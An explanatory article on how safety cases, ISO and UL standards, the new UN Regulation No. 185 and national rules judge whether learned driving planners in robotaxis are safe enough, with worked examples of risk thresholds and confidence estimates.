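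### A small example

Suppose a developer wants to run driverless taxis in a district with a 50 km/h speed limit and no snow. The car has a diffusion planner, a checker that uses reachable sets, and a stored fallback. The safety case's top claim is that release 12 will have at most one injury crash per 100,000 hours in this district. At an average speed of 15 mph, that limit equals 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about the rate in Waymo's record.

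By the 3/N rule, testing this claim directly would take 300,000 hours of driving without an injury crash. A hundred test cars driving twelve hours a day would need about eight months, and by then the engineers would probably have retrained the planner. The developer therefore divides the claim into narrower ones.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan the car follows avoids collisions if other road users keep within stated limits | Proof of the checking method, inspection and tests of the code | The road is more slippery than the proof assumes |
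| Road users keep within those limits | Counts from recorded traffic in the district | People behave differently around a driverless car |
| The software detects everyone the checker needs to know about | Labelled recordings, with a conformal bound on position errors | The recordings contain no wheelchair users |
| The car's sudden stops don't cause injuries | Closed-loop simulation and override rates | Simulated drivers brake sooner than real ones |
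| The whole car drives as the other claims predict | Supervised test drives, then crash records | The miles came from release 11 |

The developer also has to show that the subclaims together support the top claim, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the planner proposes a trajectory that would injure someone once every 100 hours, and tests suggest that the checker lets through one such trajectory in 10,000. Multiplying gives one injury crash per million hours, ten times better than the top claim requires. But this assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the planner's. If one in 500 of the dangerous trajectories happens because the perception software missed a person, and the checker uses the same software, it will pass all of those. The rate is then at least one injury crash per 50,000 hours, twice the rate that the top claim allows.

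Each entry in the right-hand column is a defeater, a fact that would undermine the claim even if the evidence were accurate. Once defeaters are written down, the developer can monitor them after launch. For example, if road users start leaving their predicted areas twice as often, the developer knows which claim to re-examine before anyone is hurt.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 is one of the four documents that matter most for a learned planner. It covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a network overlooks a pedestrian at dusk. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor. Under ISO 21448, the developer has to identify conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, search for unknown ones, set acceptance criteria and argue that the remaining risk meets them. For a diffusion planner, the search should cover random noise samples that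 lead to dangerous plans as well as difficult scenes.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the learned component. It calls for safety requirements on the network, a justified choice of training and test data, an analysis of the network's errors, and monitoring in use. A developer following it would have to explain why the demonstrations were suitable, which would have been difficult for the Parma planner because its teacher cut corners. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of a complete automated driving system. UL 4600 covers the safety case. It lists many hazards and pitfalls for the case to address, requires independent assessment, and links claims to indicators that the developer tracks on the road.

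None of the four documents sets a failure rate that every planner must meet, and none requires a formal proof. The developer chooses the threshold and has to defend it. ISO 26262 suggests a limit for random hardware failures, fewer than one per 100 million hours for the most critical functions, because engineers know how often chips fail. They have no comparable record for networks that change with every retraining. Even for conventional software, ISO 26262 only recommends formal verification. A manufacturer can therefore follow all four documents and still have a planner that drives worse than people do, if the manufacturer set weak acceptance criteria and the assessor accepted them.

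### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving, one for each of the two treaties that govern the field. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals, including EU members, the UK and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for parties to the other treaty, including the United States and China. Those parties must write it into their own rules before it binds any manufacturer.

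Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July that they had six months to object, and that the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

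The rules require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). They set no numerical threshold for either requirement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that there is no single performance metric. In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on audited safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass/fail tests.

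This gives the approving authority wide discretion. Switzerland's representative asked whether an authority that accepts another country's approval also needs the competencies the regulation requires. The British representative replied that only the authority granting the approval needs them. A country may therefore admit a car based on a judgement that its own officials are not equipped to make.

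The drafters already know that the rules have gaps. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from September that found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provisions. A Japanese paper from October notes that the decisions of end-to-end systems are hard to inspect, reproduce or trace after a crash, and proposes working out whether these systems need their own requirements. Both problems affect generative planners, since a planner that passes an approval test with one random seed may fail it with another. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but considers them the start of a framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

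After approval, manufacturers have to monitor their cars and report safety-related occurrences. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs includes reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". Crashes are too rare to reveal a change in safety quickly, so the European Commission has also studied warning signs. In a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with 0.832. The dataset comes from human driving, so a generative planner's crashes may have different warning signs.

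### Who judges and who reports

The table gives the position in October 2026.

| | Status | Who judges the evidence | Reports after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objection until the end of January 2027 | The national authority that grants approval | Safety-related occurrences and performance in service |
| European Union | Own approval rules since 2022 | National type-approval authorities | In-use data, to those authorities |
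| United Kingdom | Act passed in 2024, detailed rules still to come | Vehicle approval authority, then the transport secretary | Duties to follow in secondary legislation |
| United States | No federal approval before sale | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if it suspects a defect | Crashes, to NHTSA |
| China | National rule based on the UN draft, alongside a pilot scheme | The industry ministry and other ministries | Accidents, under the pilot scheme |

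The European Union requires safety documents from manufacturers as well as performance tests, because automated driving systems are too complex for tests alone. An annex to its rules gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion, though a manufacturer may argue for another measure. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, a little under a third of the current US rate. The original rules allowed approval only in small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of a type per year. A 2026 amendment starts to lift that limit with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, but the limit still applies to robotaxis.

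Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN text to supply much of the technical content at the approval stage, and authorisation, operator licensing and supervision in use to remain British. These British parts still need secondary legislation.

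In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which tests how a planner drives. No federal official has to accept a safety case before launch, though states such as California issue permits. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that parties to the global regulation are expected to start incorporating it, but may decline if they give their reasons in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027. Crash reporting is compulsory, and NHTSA has asked to renew the requirement for three years in a streamlined form.

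China's representative told the UN working party in January that the country's regulation follows the global draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those additions could matter more to developers than the shared text, because that text leaves much to judgement.

### Three meanings of safe enough

The simplest acceptance rule compares only a self-driving car's crash rate with that of the average human driver. A car that passes reduces harm if it replaces typical driving. In Streetsblog USA, Marco Conner objects that human drivers kill and injure so many people that merely matching them would mean accepting the harm the technology is supposed to remove.

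A careful and competent driver is a different kind of benchmark, because it describes how someone would drive in a particular situation. Guidance to an earlier UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, specified a model driver for sudden hazards on motorways. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 to start braking, then brakes at 0.774 g. At 15 m/s, the driver needs about 32 metres to stop, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. An automated car should therefore avoid an obstacle that appears 35 metres ahead. If the obstacle appears at 25 metres, a collision would not count against the car, even though a computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds could stop in about 19.

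A self-driving system can pass a test based on crash rates and fail one based on conduct. Waymo's injury rate is far below the average driver's, but its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, which no careful and competent driver would have done.

Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* proposes a stricter test, the Gain and Guard Rule. Before full commercial deployment, a company would have to show a tenfold reduction in fatality, injury and crash rates, averaged over all the domains where its cars may drive (Gain), and no increase in any single domain (Guard). Regulators would control each of five stages, from simulation to full deployment, and could intervene if cars persistently broke the law, even without a crash. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, endorses the rule and says some systems already meet it. By Waymo's own figures, its fleet has about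 19 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers but only 5.6 times fewer injury crashes, so it would fail the tenfold requirement unless Families for Safe Streets relaxed the rule for minor injuries.

Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* points out that a threshold that is too strict also leads to deaths, as one that is too lax does, because human drivers go on causing crashes that automated cars would have avoided. Over 100 billion miles, human drivers at the current US rate would kill about 1,100 people, and an automated fleet with half their death rate would kill 550. The tenfold rule would keep that fleet out of full deployment. The stages weaken this objection, since cars could carry passengers in limited numbers while the evidence builds up, but only if regulators move promising systems forward quickly.

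### What an average can hide

Suppose human drivers face the same risk everywhere, and call it 1. A self-driving fleet has a risk of 0.05 on 99% of its miles and 1.5 on the remaining 1%, perhaps around roadworks. Its average is

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.0645,

which makes it about 15 times safer than human drivers. It passes the Gain test comfortably and fails the Guard test. The roadworks cause 23% of its crashes in 1% of its miles.

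The result can depend on the assumption that people are equally likely to crash at roadworks and elsewhere. If they were 20 times more likely to crash at roadworks, and the fleet still had 1.5 times their risk there, a comparison of total crashes would make the fleet only 3.4 times safer than human drivers. Averaging the relative risks by mileage would still make it 15 times safer. The summary of the rule uses the term "exposure-weighted average", which could mean either calculation, so a regulator adopting the rule would have to choose one.

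Some developers and researchers would like a single trust score that combines everything known about a planner. A simple version is 100 × (1 − relative risk), averaged over miles. The fleet above scores 94, while a fleet with one tenth of the human risk on every mile scores 90, so the score ranks a fleet that fails Gain and Guard above one that passes it. Scores that also include comfort, calibration or simulation results have a further problem, because someone has to decide how much weight each of these gets relative to collisions.

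Publishing the lowest score for any domain would reveal the roadworks' score of −50. But a company can hide that score again by defining the domain more broadly. If "roads with temporary signs" covers the roadworks and nine times as many easy miles, the domain's relative risk is 0.195 and its score is about 80. A composite score is good enough to decide which of fifty experimental planners to test next. For approval, the regulator should see the separate rates and define the domains before seeing the results.

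Narrow domains take a long time to test. Waymo's benchmark uses a human injury rate of 3.77 per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than this in a domain, a fleet needs to drive about 0.8 million miles there without an injury crash. If the domain makes up 1% of its driving, the whole fleet has to cover 80 million miles, which would take Waymo about five months. Showing the same for deaths would take 27 billion fleet miles, or more than 130 years at Waymo's current pace. Regulators could apply the Guard test to injuries, but for deaths in small domains they would have to rely on other evidence.

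### NVIDIA's Halos SAFE

Companies that supply self-driving technology now also sell tools for producing this evidence. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* presents Halos SAFE as a framework that tests driving scenarios in simulation and assesses them against safety requirements. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, appears to describe the same framework under an earlier name.

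The framework's central rule is that each requirement must state what the car has to do and how certain the developer has to be that it does so. One example for a supervised system allows one serious traffic conflict at intersections per 20,000 hours of driving. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours with no such conflict, or about 95,000 hours with one. Engineers then simulate only the intersections from those hours. To measure the simulator's realism, they rerun a recorded drive with the same software and inputs and compare the result with what happened on the road. The safety argument must also account for errors in the automatic labels and in the programs that detect failures.

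Topan and colleagues also warn of "risk transfer", where an average failure rate meets its target but the failures fall on one group. Their example, from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, is a car that is safer than human drivers overall but whose crashes mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

The hardest step is showing that meeting a component's target makes the whole car safe enough. Topan and colleagues set the overall goal at no more than one death per 10 million to 100 million hours. One of their illustrative requirements for driverless cars allows one camera error relevant to lane changes per 10,000 hours. At that rate, meeting even the looser goal would require that no more than one in 1,000 of these errors cause a death, assuming no deaths from other causes. They don't give evidence for such a ratio, so a developer using their framework would have to supply it.

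Halos SAFE is not a certification. NVIDIA reports that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety management planning and test strategy for its driverless system against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. This independent assessment covers the plans, not how often a car with NVIDIA's planner crashes. A carmaker that buys the tools still has to write its own safety case and convince an approval authority. The authority should bear in mind that NVIDIA sells both the simulator and the system being tested.

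### Putting a number on confidence

Even a well-organised safety case leaves some doubt, and researchers disagree about whether assessors should express that doubt as a probability. Doing so can correct badly mistaken intuitions. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five subclaims in the taxi example. Confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%, and it is 77% if the doubts are independent. To guarantee 95% confidence in all five together, the assessor would need 99% confidence in each.

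Stating confidence as a number also lets the assessor calculate how much the remaining doubt matters. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the taxi crashes at most once in a million trips. In the worst case, the other 1% is the chance that the taxi crashes on every trip, so the chance of a crash on the next trip is about 1%. The doubt contributes 10,000 times as much to this figure as the claimed crash rate does. If the taxi then completes 10,000 trips without a crash, it is almost certainly not one that crashes often, and the worst case falls to about 1.4 in a million. This assumes that the trips are independent and resemble future ones. A modest amount of testing can therefore add a lot to a strong safety argument, though it would prove little without one.

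The 99% figure is the weakness because it is hard to check. Assessors can compare a weather forecaster's probabilities with the weather on hundreds of days, but they have no large collection of safety cases with known outcomes. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence and showed that they can give implausible results and that their supporters had offered little evidence that they work. A calculated figure may also discourage people from looking for mistakes. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. This was partly because those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, so they would presumably have given it a high probability.

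The best compromise is to calculate confidence only where counts support it, as with missed detections in labelled recordings. For other doubts, such as whether the recordings lack some kind of road user, the developer should describe the search for counterexamples and let an independent assessor continue it. Reports from cars in service could eventually make judgements about these doubts less arbitrary. If authorities recorded each developer's stated confidence and compared it with how the approved cars later performed, they would learn which developers' estimates are reliable.
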